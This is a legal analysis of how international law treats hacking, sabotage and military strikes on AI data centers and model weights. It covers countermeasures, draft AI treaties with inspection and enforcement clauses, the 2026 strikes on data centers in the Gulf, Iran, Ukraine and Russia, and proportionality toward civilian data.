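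Under Article 39, negligence by the injured state, or by the company for which it claims, can reduce the compensation. A government might therefore recover less if the developer left its weights on a poorly protected server.

### Sanctions, expulsions and help from allies

State B can respond to spying or sabotage without proving a breach if its response is itself lawful. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. In December 2016, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials over interference in its election. State B could also expel diplomats, deny visas or stop selling chips to State A, unless a treaty requires it to keep trading. If one does, State B needs an exception in that treaty or must justify the embargo as a countermeasure.

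Kurosaki notes that the United States has used sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers since 2014, when it charged Chinese army officers. These measures penalize hackers after the event and do not protect the weights. Allies can adopt them in parallel, each under its own domestic law. In his view, a collective response that goes beyond retorsion would require the allies to determine jointly that the intrusion violated international law.

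States disagree about whether allies may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. In 1986 the International Court of Justice said that Nicaragua's help to rebels in El Salvador could have justified proportionate countermeasures by El Salvador, but not by the United States. The International Law Commission left the issue open in Article 54 of its articles on state responsibility, which preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures" without saying whether those include countermeasures. Estonia said in 2019 that states may take countermeasures to support an injured state. France rejected the idea the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough state practice to support the idea.

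The dispute matters most to countries that host data centers but have few hackers of their own. If State A wrecked a model in such a country, the victim might have a right to respond but no means to do it. An ally could give the victim evidence or software and let it decide whether to act. This help would probably be lawful, because the ally would be assisting a lawful countermeasure rather than a wrongful act.

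A government that denies the sovereignty rule cannot answer the copying of weights with a countermeasure when it is the victim. This disadvantages Britain less than Kurosaki suggests, because Britain's view also makes many of its own intrusions lawful. British hackers could break into State A's network to learn what it was doing with the weights, and Britain would regard that as ordinary spying. Britain would need an excuse only for something it considers unlawful, such as freezing a military cluster to force State A to delete its copy. But states that accept the sovereignty rule would see even the break-in as a breach, and Britain could not easily justify it by citing the theft as an earlier wrong.

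### How a treaty could change the answer

State A now has no prior wrong by State B to respond to, but a treaty could change that. If State B promised not to train models above a certain size and then trained one, the other parties could demand that it stop and, if it refused, take countermeasures short of force.

Such a treaty might also avoid the dispute over countermeasures by allies, because each party could take countermeasures as an injured state. Under Article 42, a breach injures every party if it radically changes the position of all the others, and the Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. A ban on superintelligence would probably qualify, because each party would give up the technology only if the rest did.

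Arms control agreements have also protected some kinds of spying. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defenses, and each side checked the other with "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Article XII required each party to use these means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law" and not to interfere with the other's, according to the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, says the parties also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment.

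Because Article XII referred to international law, it did not legalize every method of collecting information. It protected a satellite passing over a missile site but would not have protected a spy plane in Soviet airspace. The protection also lasted only as long as the treaty did. The United States withdrew in June 2002, six months after giving notice, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

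New START, a later treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, contained similar commitments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, these commitments and the treaty's limits on weapons gave each government confidence about the other. Russia halted inspections in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

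### Monitoring and enforcement in draft AI treaties

Proposals for AI treaties differ most over what should happen to a state that cheats. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) concentrates on monitoring. Article V would require states to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware and to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators. Each party would take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, a phrase too vague to count as consent to sabotage.

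*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty on superintelligence might need little enforcement. If leaders understood that a race could end in disaster for everyone, rational states would have no reason to cheat, and fear of war would deter any others. The paper contrasts this with a 2023 article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A treaty without an airstrike clause would fit the UN Charter more easily. But the argument assumes that governments agree about the danger. A government that thought superintelligence would be safe and profitable would still be tempted to cheat.

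The draft by Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains much more detailed rules. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, and each party would have 120 days to register its clusters. A party that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, but the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

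The two countries would therefore rely heavily on their own intelligence. The MIRI draft copies the ABM Treaty's rules on national technical means but expands the definition to include "cyber" capabilities. The treaty might then seem to protect hacking a data center to check what it was training. But the draft also keeps the requirement to respect international law, so the unresolved dispute over sovereignty would still apply. State A could argue that "cyber" would be nearly pointless if the treaty protected no intrusion. State B could answer that the word covers monitoring internet traffic from outside, and the draft does not settle the matter.

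The ban on concealment raises a similar problem. Encrypting model weights protects them from thieves but also hides them from a foreign agency verifying compliance. A clause in the ABM Treaty let the parties keep their current construction practices. The MIRI draft has no equivalent for ordinary computer security, and negotiators would need to add one.

Article XII of the draft authorizes "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally taken after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, though it may wait until "security permits". The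 other parties agree not to retaliate.

This clause could work as advance consent to sabotage between parties, as long as the sabotage falls short of force. State B would have agreed to this when it joined, and the treaty's rules on evidence and notice could replace the stricter rules for countermeasures. The safeguard is a review by the Executive Council, but the Council probably could not find against the United States or China without that country's own vote.

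Advance consent to military force is much more doubtful. The nearest precedents are the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the organization intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes, and the 1960 treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to preserve Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on the 1960 treaty when it invaded in 1974, but Cyprus denied that the treaty permitted force. State B could also argue that it had withdrawn its consent before the missiles arrived. The draft also invokes self-defense, but its members cannot widen that right by agreement.

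Under the draft, a party could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterward. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council can bind all UN members, regardless of which treaties they have joined. The coalition would not have that power over a state that had left.

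## When a data center is a lawful target in war

When State A and State B are at war, State A may attack the data center only if it is a military objective. Whether it qualifies depends on what it does for State B's armed forces, regardless of who started the war.

### The test in Article 52(2)

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action", and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it "offers a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, which nobody may deliberately attack. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer from Just Security, explains that the same definition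 binds them as customary law.

An object can contribute to military action in four ways:

- Nature: what the object inherently is. A fighter jet qualifies even when it is parked. A commercial data center does not qualify this way, because servers have no inherent military character.
- Location: where it stands. A bridge may qualify because enemy supplies have to cross it, and a data center might qualify because it sits inside an army base.
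- Use: what it does now, such as processing satellite images for the army.
- Purpose: what the enemy intends to do with it later. The attacker needs reliable evidence of that intention. It is not enough that the enemy could convert the object to military use.

The contribution to military action must be real, but it doesn't have to be direct. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, a data center meets this part of the test if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it only keeps personnel files on the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers. The share of civilian use makes no difference at this stage. A power station that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes, although the attacker must still weigh the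 expected harm to civilians before striking it.

The attacker must also expect a concrete military gain, though the gain may come later. Hurting the enemy's economy or frightening its public does not count. In 2005, however, a commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia upheld the bombing of an Eritrean power station, saying that few military advantages were "more evident than effective pressure to end an armed conflict". The July primer objects that this removes the word "military" from the test. The objection is sound, since almost any attack that is painful enough to civilians puts pressure on their government.

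State A has to apply the test to each object at the time of each attack. If State B's army moves its software out of a data center in May and has no plans to return, the building is civilian again in June. State A also can't declare State B's whole AI industry a military objective and attack its facilities without assessing each one.

### When the attacker is unsure

Outsiders can rarely tell what a data center is running. State A's satellite photograph shows roughly how much power the site draws, but not who rents the servers. A source inside the company or an intercepted message would be much better evidence, so spying may help State A comply with the law.

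Under Article 52(3) of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The treaty's examples are places of worship, homes and schools. The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption. In 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual, which now requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the information available to them indicates that it is a military objective.

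No army could fight if it had to be certain about every target, but lawyers disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. In the March analysis, the answer depends on how valuable the intended effect is, how likely the attack is to achieve it, how uncertain the identification is and how many civilians would suffer from a mistake. This should make commanders especially careful with large commercial data centers, because they may not know which hospitals or banks depend on the servers.

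### Objects that sustain the war economy

The United States reads "military action" more broadly than most states do. In its view, an object can qualify as a lawful target by contributing to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", which includes exports that pay for the war. American lawyers cite the Union army's destruction of Confederate cotton in the Civil War. The United States also bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks and stores of cash in 2015 and 2016.

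According to the July primer, most other governments and scholars reject this reading because almost every productive business in a country at war could be said to sustain the war effort. The military gain is also hard to predict, since a government that loses revenue can borrow money or cut other spending. A refinery that fuels enemy tanks is a military objective under either reading, regardless of how much money it earns.

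The American reading could expose American AI companies to attack. An enemy could argue that their profits and taxes help pay for the Pentagon, then bomb data centers that have no military customers. The United States might reply that cotton was a main source of income for the Confederacy, as oil was for the Islamic State, and that no AI company matters nearly as much to the American budget. This distinction is reasonable, but "war-sustaining" is a vague standard, and an enemy could interpret it more broadly.

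### Strikes in the Gulf and Iran

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started fires. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, reportedly by a drone that hit nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at that site. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the strikes the first documented military operation that deliberately targeted commercial data centers.

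The strikes cut power and damaged the buildings, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. In September, Amazon said it was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*. SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights organization, reports that later Iranian attacks in March and April further damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain.

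Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The Guards then announced on March 11 that they would attack 29 offices and data centers belonging to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*. On March 31 they threatened 18 companies, most of them American technology firms. They reportedly said that such companies were essential to finding and tracking their enemies' assassination targets. The Truthdig article noted that the Guards had not yet carried out either threat.

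Reports of strikes on data centers in Iran are harder to confirm. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5. SMEX attributes the same claim to civil society reports and says that one of the sites was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a strike on March 11 hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah that held salary records for the Guards and the regular army, disrupting soldiers' pay. Egypt Independent reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes.

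### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia began systematically attacking data centers in Kyiv in September 2026. A strike on the Parkovyi center on September 23 disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to UNN's *Russian strikes on data centers* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that an attack the same day destroyed a data center belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Three days later Russia hit the Cosmonova center twice, and its owner said it would not reopen.

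Russia's Defense Ministry has claimed that many of its targets had a military use. The Russian technology site CNews lists several of these claims in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The ministry said that the De Novo data center processed intelligence for Ukraine's army, that New-Telco was a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defense ministry's internet traffic, and that United DC handled international communications for the security services. It also said that Vodafone and Omega Telecom data centers supplied the army with high-speed internet. In early October, Russia struck a data center of the bank Ukrsibbank in Kyiv, claiming that it stored and processed intelligence. On the night of December 2, drones hit a center in Dnipro that, according to the ministry, helped the army process intelligence and satellite images.

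Ukraine retaliated between October 8 and 18 with drone strikes on three data centers owned by the technology company Yandex, one that Sberbank was still building and one owned by the social media company VK, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. The attack knocked parts of Yandex's 63-megawatt Kaluga site, the largest data center in Russia, offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The Yandex sites that were hit also housed three supercomputers with American chips, according to Mint. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* reports that the drones also hit a facility of Russia's Federal Tax Service.

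Ukraine aimed to disrupt military planning and communications, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026). But the article also quotes an unnamed senior official familiar with the operation as saying that Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that two could play at this game.

### Whether the stated reasons hold up

Taken literally, Iran's stated reason for the attack, to find out what the sites did, would make it unlawful, because an attacker must establish what a building does before bombing it. The March analysis considers it more likely that Iran attacked because American or other enemy forces might have been using the sites.

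There is little public evidence of such use. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code during the war, presumably through Amazon data centers, but no published evidence shows that this computing took place in the Gulf. The Pentagon generally requires contractors to store its data in the United States or on its own premises. Running AI models in the Gulf is more plausible than storing secrets there, because nearby servers respond faster. The March analysis concludes that Iran attacked civilian objects if its enemies' forces were not using the data centers and almost certainly would not have used them later.

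Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They are right that nobody has shown any military use of the sites. But guilt depends on what the attackers knew, and Iran may have had intelligence that it has not released. Moffet and Travers found too little information to reach the same conclusion about the reported American and Israeli strikes in Tehran.

The Iranian news agency Mehr News has tried to defend the attacks in legal terms. Its *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* accepts that a data center's military importance does not by itself justify an attack, and that the attacker must examine what the site actually does and what advantage the strike would bring. It then concludes that Iran's strikes were legitimate because the targets supported American operations, but it offers no evidence for that disputed claim.

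Russia's reasons fit the definition better. A center that processes intelligence or satellite images for an army makes an effective contribution to military action, so several of Russia's targets met that part of the definition if the ministry's claims are true. Supplying the army with internet access is a weaker reason but may also be enough, as supplying a command post with electricity is for a power station. But these are Russia's own claims, and it is doubtful that an attack brings a definite military advantage when internet traffic can take another route. A representative of an internet exchange told The Kyiv Independent that cutting off Ukraine's internet would take continuous strikes on a hundred sites. A Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War told the newspaper that the attacks fit a broader campaign to damage the economy and make civilian life harder, neither of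 which is a military advantage.

The Ukrainian official's remark suggests retaliation, which would not justify the strikes. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful attack meant to make the enemy stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine may strike a data center only if it is a military objective. Kubo Macak told mitk.am that there may be grounds for treating a data center as one if the attacker knows it stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, thinks the strikes probably break the law of armed conflict. The Sberbank site is especially hard to justify by its use because it was still under construction, so Ukraine would need evidence that Russia's army was going to use it.

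SMEX argues that data centers should never be lawful targets. No existing rule goes that far, but states could give data centers special protection by treaty, as they have for hospitals and, under Additional Protocol I, nuclear power stations. A complete ban would reward an army for moving its targeting software into a commercial data center, so governments would probably insist that protection end once the military began using the building. Attackers would then still have to find out who is using the servers.

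### Military contracts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle supply the Pentagon under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. Amazon alone has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers. If the contract made all of them military objectives, an enemy of the United States could bomb servers that had never handled a military file, in dozens of countries.

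A company's contract with the military does not make all its property a lawful target, because the test applies to each particular object. The March analysis therefore gives no weight to Amazon's relationship with the Pentagon in itself. The data center under attack must serve the armed forces or be certain to do so later. The Revolutionary Guards, however, list companies and treat whatever those companies own as a target. An office in Dubai where salespeople sell software to banks contributes nothing to military action, even if colleagues in Virginia sell the same software to the US Air Force.

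Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, law professors at the US Military Academy, give contracts more weight in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They write that a contract for the military use of a data center's equipment can be enough to show how the enemy intends to use it. This conflicts with the March analysis less than it first seems to, because they mean a contract for the equipment in question. If State B's air force has reserved one hall of the data center from January, State A has good evidence of that hall's purpose, but a company-wide agreement that lets the air force buy computing without specifying a location is poor evidence about any one building.

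### The parts of a data center

Alcala and Nasu argue that a data center should be assessed in three parts rather than as a single object: the building with its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and software. In their view, the building usually has no military character of its own and becomes a military objective mainly because of what the servers inside it do or will do.

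Under this approach, if a campus has four separate server halls and State B's army uses only one, State A may treat only that hall as a military objective. The July primer reaches the same result for a fuel depot in which only some tanks hold military fuel. The other tanks remain civilian, whatever the owner calls the whole site.

Lawyers disagree about the status of a building that houses both civilian and military servers. Most treat the entire building as a military objective once any part of it contributes to military action. The primer takes the minority view that the rest keeps its civilian status if the attacker can identify and precisely hit only the military part. For missile strikes, the two views will often lead to the same result, since fire spreads through a building. They differ more for cyber operations, because a hacker may be able to shut down an army's servers and leave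 a bank's running.

The cooling plant and the power supply need to be assessed separately from the data center. If the army's servers would stop without a particular chiller, that chiller contributes to military action, and destroying it alone may be enough. A public power station that also supplies the site can qualify as a military objective too. If it is a nuclear station, Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, with very narrow exceptions. States outside the protocol must at least take particular care to avoid such a release.

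### Four data centers in State B

Suppose that State A is at war with State B and has reliable intelligence about four sites.

The army uses one of them to run targeting software. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) notes that American forces in Iran reportedly used AI to help find and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so such software plainly contributes to military action. State B might argue that destroying the site would bring no definite advantage because the software would move to other servers. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying one of several copies of a file may not bring the necessary advantage. The March analysis finds a definite advantage even then, but a small one that justifies less harm to civilians. This disagreement matters most for stored data. Software that needs thousands of scarce chips can't move as easily, and interrupting it for even a day could spoil an offensive.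 On these facts, the site is a military objective.

Another site stores payroll records for civilian companies. It is a civilian object, so State A may not attack it to make the companies' workers angry with their government. Bank Sepah's data center was a harder case because it held soldiers' pay records. Late wages may make soldiers less willing to fight, but an attacker could rarely predict when that would affect the fighting. Paying the army could count as sustaining the war under the American reading, but the majority's reading would require a closer link to operations, such as the same servers managing ammunition deliveries.

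A third site is training a general model that State B's army may use later. The July primer discusses a similar problem raised by Ukraine's strikes that month on two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. They were making an effective contribution to military action if they regularly sent parts to the military, but they were civilian if they only stocked ordinary electronics that the army might one day buy. A model without a military customer is closer to the ordinary electronics.

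Alcala and Nasu go further, suggesting that computers with exceptional processing power may be lawful targets before any military use, because the enemy could use them for battlefield simulations. They point out that states have long treated oil refineries as targets. But nearly every large AI cluster could run such simulations, so a test based on capability alone would expose the whole industry to attack. Alcala and Nasu also warn against presuming that such sites are targetable. The stricter rule, which requires reliable evidence of intended military use, is better suited to general-purpose machines.

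A decree by President Putin requires private data centers in Russia to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for possible government use and to hand it over within 24 hours of an instruction, according to TechRadar. Ukraine would have a weak claim that the decree gives every private data center in Russia a military purpose, because the reserve is for domestic information services and the owners may use it until the government asks for it. An instruction to hand particular servers to the army would be much stronger evidence of a military purpose.

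The Red Cross commentary on the protocol rejects attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages". The power of an unfinished model is usually indeterminate, so State A would usually have a weak case for attacking, even if it argued that waiting could let State B use the model to win the war. Its case would be much stronger if State B's army had ordered the model and set a date for using it. State A could then strike during training, because the advantage doesn't have to be immediate.

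The fourth site finished training a model that the army now uses. According to the March analysis, this past training does not make the site a military objective. The army already has a copy of the weights, so bombing the site would not take the model away. The site is a military objective if it still runs or updates the model for the army, or if State A has good evidence that it will train the next military version. Developers often update their models, so State A may find such evidence, but it can't assume that the site will train the next version.

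### A data center in a neutral state

Suppose instead that State B's army runs its targeting software on rented servers in State C, which is not taking part in the war. The servers meet both parts of the test, but a Hague Convention of 1907 makes neutral territory inviolable. A missile strike there would also be a use of force against State C, so State A would need to justify it under the UN Charter. The strike would also start a separate armed conflict between States A and C. According to the March analysis, Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain started conflicts with both countries.

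Armies and companies already keep data abroad. An Israeli military intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off its access. MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia before Russia destroyed its building in Kyiv. Since the October strikes, Russian companies have looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. Moving civilian data abroad does not give an enemy the right to attack it there.

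As a neutral state, State C may not knowingly let either side conduct military operations from its territory. The 1907 convention does not require it to stop the warring states from using telegraph and telephone cables, as long as it treats both sides alike. State C could argue that rented servers are the modern equivalent. State A could reply that a cable only carries messages, while these servers help choose what State B bombs. State C has the better argument about the army's ordinary email, but State A's is stronger for targeting software.

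Even then, State A would first have to ask State C to end the military use. If State C failed to do so, the Tallinn Manual would allow State A to take the steps needed to end the violation of neutrality, but lawyers disagree about whether those steps can include force now that the UN Charter restricts it. State A would find it much easier to justify a cyber operation that cut State B's connection to the servers than a missile strike on the building.

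## Harm to civilians and civilian data when a data center is attacked

Suppose State B's data center is a military objective because its army runs targeting software there. State A may attack it unless the attack would do excessive harm to civilians and their property. Lawyers disagree about which losses count as harm. A burned civilian server might, but it is less clear whether a frozen bank account or a deleted file does.

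### Proportionality and precautions

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This wording comes from Article 51 of Additional Protocol I. As customary law, the rule also binds states that have not joined the protocol.

Whether harm to civilians is excessive depends on the military advantage expected from the attack as well as the extent of the harm. Killing ten civilians may be proportionate if the attack is expected to halt a major offensive, while killing one may be excessive if it is expected to achieve almost nothing. As Just Security's *Digital Tech Companies in War* explains, the law may permit an attack on a technology company's office that kills a bystander, if the office is a military objective. Proportionality depends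 on what the commander could reasonably have expected before the attack, not on its actual results.

A separate duty of precaution applies even when the expected harm is not excessive. Under Article 57, State A must do everything feasible to verify its target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it proves disproportionate. If destroying an outdoor chiller would stop the army's servers for as long as bombing the server hall, with less harm to civilians, State A must choose the chiller. It must also warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. A warning would let banks copy their data elsewhere, but it would also let the army move its software, so State A could often justify not giving one.

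### Civilian servers in a shared building

Lawyers who treat a shared building as a single military objective disagree about whether its civilian servers count in the proportionality assessment. According to Just Security's March analysis of the Amazon strikes, the United States and Israel do not require an attacker to count those servers if it cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The attacker must still count the civilians in the building and damage to neighboring property. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must also weigh the loss of any servers it can identify as purely civilian.

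Suppose the building holds 10,000 servers worth $20,000 each. The army uses 1,000 of them, and the other 9,000 serve banks, shops and an ambulance service. State A plans a missile strike for a time when the building is empty. It expects to destroy every server and stop the targeting software for five days during an offensive. It also expects three patients to die because ambulance dispatchers will have to work on paper.

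Only the three deaths count as civilian harm under the American and Israeli view, while the $180 million worth of civilian servers also counts under the Red Cross view. The law has no formula for weighing this harm against five days of military advantage, but a commander could reasonably find the strike proportionate under both views if those days might decide the offensive.

The disagreement matters most when an attack endangers property but not people. If the dispatchers have a backup system and the army can restart its software elsewhere within two hours, State A expects no deaths and only a small military gain. Under the American and Israeli view, there is no civilian harm to weigh against that gain, so the strike is permitted. Under the Red Cross view, destroying $180 million of civilian property for a two-hour interruption would probably be excessive.

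It also affects the choice of weapon. If hackers could disable only the 1,000 military servers for as long as the missile would, State A would have to use the hackers instead under the Red Cross view, if feasible. Under the American and Israeli view, it would have to do so only in the first version of the example, where three people die, because those deaths count under either view.

In a commercial cloud, State A may be unable to tell which servers are civilian. In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?*, Swedish army captain Sävland (2026) describes a brigade that traces an enemy military service to a cloud where the computing moves between physical machines. He asks whether the target is one server, several or the whole data center. Costa Rica said in 2023 that attackers should assess each computer, cable or router separately as far as practically possible. This approach works if the army has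 its own racks, but not if one machine runs software for both the army and a bank. The Red Cross view protects fewer servers in that case, although State A would still have to consider what happens to the people who depend on them.

### Which knock-on effects count

Under both views, an attacker must consider indirect harm if it is foreseeable and involves death, injury or physical damage. This includes patient deaths that would result if the attack on the data center shut down a hospital's systems, but not inconvenience. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a system's functionality counts when nobody suffers physical harm.

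The strikes of 2026 show how much civilian disruption may fall outside the rule. After Iran hit the Amazon data centers in March, millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, in a country of nearly 11 million, were reportedly unable to pay for taxis, order food or open banking apps. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) also describes disruption to aviation, logistics and stock trading. Yet under the March analysis, an attacker would not have to count the banking outage unless it eventually led to physical harm such as severe hunger.

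Ukraine's October strikes on Yandex caused similar problems, halting two of the company's six data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Users of Yandex Pay could not see their balances, pay in shops or send money. Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along* (2026) reports that the service began to recover only on October 13, five days after the first strike. Yandex said that it kept several copies of its account records and that customers' money was not physically in the data center. Centrum.cz's *Drony ochromily ruský Google Yandex, lidé přestali vidět peníze na účtech* reports that Yandex's cloud had 64,000 business customers and that Russian commercial courts postponed hearings.

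A data outage could most clearly cause physical harm by disrupting medical devices. The Insider's *Diabetes patients in Russia lose access to glucose-monitoring apps* (2026) reports that Sinocare, which makes sensors for people with diabetes, blamed disruption on problems at its service provider after the Yandex strikes. Sinocare warned that patients might have trouble activating new sensors and that its apps might not work properly. Such sensors warn patients of dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to coma or death. Neither the warning nor the article establishes that anyone was injured, but an attacker who could foresee such injuries would have to count them when weighing the expected harm to civilians.

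State A would often struggle to foresee these effects because operators rarely disclose which services a particular data center hosts. After the strike in Vladimir, outages spread to at least six countries, including Kazakhstan and Armenia. Russia's agricultural regulator put two federal systems into emergency mode, one of which helps warn beekeepers about pesticide spraying. The regulator blamed a power cut in the region and did not say whether the systems used Yandex's cloud. A planner could not be expected to predict every such effect. But after the events of 2026, an attacker that destroys a large cloud provider's data centers can less easily claim that it could not have foreseen payment failures or disrupted medical apps.

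### Backups elsewhere

Backups can reduce both the military gain from an attack and the harm to civilians, depending on who has them. If a bank can move its records to another country within an hour, its customers may barely notice the strike. A data center is a poor target if the army using it has good backups and the businesses sharing it have none, because the attack would do lasting harm to civilians for little military gain.

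UNIDIR writes that an attacker must assess the military advantage of destroying a data center without regard to redundancy, while the March analysis takes redundancy into account. UNIDIR is addressing whether the data center is a military objective at all. Proportionality depends on the advantage the attacker anticipates, so the March analysis fits that rule better. If UNIDIR's approach also applied to proportionality, State A could justify killing civilians by citing an advantage it didn't expect to gain.

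Backups made a large difference to civilians when data centers were attacked in 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, only about one in twenty MiroHost customers lost service when Russia destroyed the company's data center in Kyiv in September, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity abroad. Amazon's customers in the Gulf were less well protected. Amazon divides each cloud region into zones so that one can take over if another fails, but the March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers were responsible for their own backups outside the region.

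In late April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). By September, most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Mint. But Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that customers who had stored data only at the affected sites permanently lost it.

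State A therefore can't assume that every civilian has a backup. It also can't assess each attack separately if it plans to destroy the data center and the backup sites in the same week. Germany, for example, holds that states judging proportionality must consider the advantage and harm of an attack as a whole. Destroying the backups would increase both State A's military gain and the harm to civilians.

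### When a cyber operation is an attack

State A might use hackers instead of a missile to avoid a fire. Proportionality and the more specific duties of precaution apply only to an "attack", as Schmitt (2024) emphasizes in *Protecting Civilians in Cyberspace*. The word means something different here from "armed attack" in the UN Charter. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy, whether in offense or defense. Under Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or damage or destroy objects.

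Burning out chips by disabling their cooling is clearly an attack under this definition. Freezing the servers is harder to classify because they remain intact. The Tallinn experts split on this much as they did over sovereignty. Most counted a loss of functionality as an attack only if the repair required new physical parts, while some also counted a loss that required reinstalling the operating system. The Red Cross goes further and considers an operation designed to disable a computer or network to be an attack.

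States also disagree about what counts as an attack. Germany says harmful effects on communication systems or stored information can be enough, even without physical damage. Denmark says an operation against data may qualify if an object needs the data to function, depending on the nature and scale of the damage. Switzerland counts operations expected to cause physical harm, directly or indirectly, but regards the rest of the definition as unsettled. If State A locked the data center's servers for a week and then released them, Germany would probably call this an attack, while most of the Tallinn experts would not.

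Merely breaking into a network and copying data is not an attack, even in Germany's view. In wartime, State A could therefore copy model weights without a proportionality assessment, but it might need one if it disabled servers to reach the files.

### Whether data is an object

Deleting data may leave every machine intact, so its legality can depend on whether data is an "object". If data is not an object, a state could delete civilian records without violating the ban on attacking civilian objects, as long as the deletion caused no physical harm or loss of functionality that counts as damage.

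Most of the Tallinn experts said that data is not an object, because it is intangible. They relied on a Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I that describes an object as something visible and tangible. A minority argued that this reading would leave valuable civilian records unprotected, which would defeat the treaty's purpose. The majority replied that the minority was describing what the law should be, not what it is.

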